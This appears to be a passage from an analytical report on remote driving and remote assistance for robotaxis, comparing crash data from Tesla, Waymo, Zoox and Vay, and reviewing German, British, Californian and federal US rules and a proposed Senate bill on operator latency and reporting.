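Tesla has not published the number of takeovers, so outsiders cannot calculate how often they fail, but they can roughly compare crashes per mile. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from an analyst's blog critical of Tesla, counts 24 crashes in nearly 2 million miles without a safety monitor, up to September 2026. A remote operator was driving in three of them. If operators had driven 1% of those miles, they would have crashed about 14 times as often per mile as the software. Driving that far would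 have taken at least 2,000 hours at 10 mph, so they almost certainly drove much less, and the true ratio is probably higher.

This does not mean that the operators drove worse than the software would have in the same places. Motorhead notes that in four of the five crashes, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took over. Operators therefore drove mostly in places the software could not get through, and did no more than minor damage. The fairest comparison would be with employees who go to a stuck car and drive it out themselves, but there are no figures for them either.

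According to the same blog, none of the more than 2,700 reports that Waymo and Zoox have filed since 2021 describes a remote operator driving at the time of a crash. This fits what both companies say about their operations. It does not rule out crashes that followed bad remote advice, because the automated driving system is still driving in those cases.

The way companies report crashes makes those involving remote operation or remote assistance hard to count. In two of its five reports, Tesla did not record a remote operator in the field for the driver and mentioned one only in the written account. Tesla also reported its automated system as engaged in all five. IIHS, the American insurers' road safety institute, has asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, to separate remote operation from remote assistance in that field and define both carefully.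 This would take little effort and would let researchers compare the two without reading every account.

### Services that drive remotely every day

Vay routinely uses remote driving, which Tesla uses as a last resort. Since January 2024, Vay's remote drivers have brought empty cars to customers in Las Vegas, who then get in and drive themselves. The service avoids some of the difficulties of a robotaxi because no passenger is on board while the operator drives, and the company can choose streets with good network coverage in advance.

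The 35 mph street limit for Vay's trainees is slightly above the roughly 30 mph that the delay and reaction times allow for trained drivers, but the trainees averaged only 13 mph.

The trainees improved most over their first 400 km, or about 19 hours at that speed. A Tesla operator limited to 10 mph would need at least 25 hours of direct control to cover the same distance. If takeovers are as rare as Tesla says and last perhaps a minute or two each, most of its operators may never get that much practice on real streets. Tesla says it trains them in the classroom and behind the wheel and tests them on simulated cases, but it does not say how many hours they train or how far they drive. An operator who drives remotely every day is probably safer than one who does so only in an emergency.

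Remote assistants need different skills, and their training is also hard to compare. Motional trains its agents for about 60 days. May Mobility starts with a bootcamp of several days, followed by certification and supervised work on live vehicles. Waymo retrains its agents every six months.

Vay's training figures do not give a crash rate for its commercial service, in which nobody in the car can intervene.

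### Germany and Britain

Germany has an ordinance specifically for remote driving, the Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung, which came into force on 1 December 2025 as a five-year trial. It allows companies to drive vehicles remotely on public roads with nobody on board if the authorities have approved both the vehicle and its operating area. Vay previously needed an exemption to do this in Hamburg.

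Approving areas, like Vay's whitelisting, can exclude places where the signal is always weak, but it cannot account for temporary congestion when a crowd overloads the network.

British law is less clear. It does not mention remote driving, but regulations from 1986 require drivers to have proper control of the vehicle and a full view of the road and traffic ahead. It is debatable whether screens give a full view. In its 2023 advice, the Law Commission recommended prohibiting remote driving beyond the operator's line of sight without a safety driver on board, unless a company gets special permission by showing that its system is safe. Its reasons were unreliable connections, limited situation awareness and the risk of hacking, rather than a particular latency.

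The Law Commission also recommended a ban on remote driving from abroad, mainly because British authorities would struggle to enforce the law against a driver in another country. This is a stronger argument against overseas operators than latency, and it applies in part to Waymo's agents in the Philippines, although they advise and do not drive. The Senate report objects that these agents hold Philippine licences, not American ones. There is no direct evidence yet that this leads to more mistakes, and the agent who gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin was in Michigan.

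The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a licensed company responsible for journeys that self-driving vehicles make without a driver on board. The British government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. Companies voluntarily follow BSI's stricter guidance on remote operators' awareness and response time.

### California and the federal government

In 2018, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted rules that required companies testing cars without a driver to train their remote operators. The companies also needed a communication link that reports the car's position and status and lets the remote operator talk to passengers. The rules set no maximum latency. Zoox said in March 2026 that its programme meets the training requirement.

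A later Californian law, AB 1777, does set a time limit. Since July 2026, emergency services have been able to send a company a message closing off an area, and the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid it within two minutes. Remote operators can realistically meet this limit because the cars do the driving and the company can send one instruction to all of them. It is harder to meet when the network fails or when a car has already stopped and is waiting for an operator's answer.

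At the federal level, NHTSA requires companies to report crashes, but this does not limit what remote operators may do. The one exception is Zoox, whose robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals. It operates under a federal exemption that expressly permits its form of remote assistance and sets training and reporting requirements. NHTSA could do the same for other companies, but only where they need its permission.

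On 31 March 2026, Senator Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate the autonomous vehicle industry's remote assistance. He also promised a bill that, according to the announcement reproduced by Capitol Releases, would set standards for latency, operators' location and qualifications, and reporting. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that Markey was still working on the bill.

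Little evidence supports a latency limit for remote assistance, as the Senate report acknowledges. Much more evidence supports one for remote driving, but that limit would have to cover the whole control loop and be lower at higher speeds. A bill that set the same limit for both would restrict Waymo's agents for no clear benefit, and a Tesla operator could meet it and still have a low-speed crash, such as hitting a dumpster at 1 mph.

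### The industry's own standard

The American companies mostly refer to the best practice that the AVSC published in 2023. Aurora, which belongs to the consortium and says it led the work, explains that the document limits remote assistance to information or advice, and covers how operators are trained and how they respond when a vehicle requests help. In 2025, Waymo had the testing company TÜV SÜD audit its programme against the document, which included a visit of several days to one of Waymo's centres.

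The audit is useful evidence that Waymo's agents advise rather than drive, because TÜV SÜD observed them at work. It is weaker evidence that their advice is safe, because the companies wrote the standard themselves and agents can follow a procedure and still give a wrong answer. Waymo measures how often its agents are right and how long they take, but has not published the results.

The reporting rules in Markey's bill could therefore do more good than its latency limit. If companies had to report how many requests their operators answer, how old the operator's video was when the vehicle acted, and how many answers were wrong, regulators could see whether slow connections lead to mistakes. For direct control, regulators would need the number of takeovers and the distance driven to calculate a crash rate from Tesla's five crashes.
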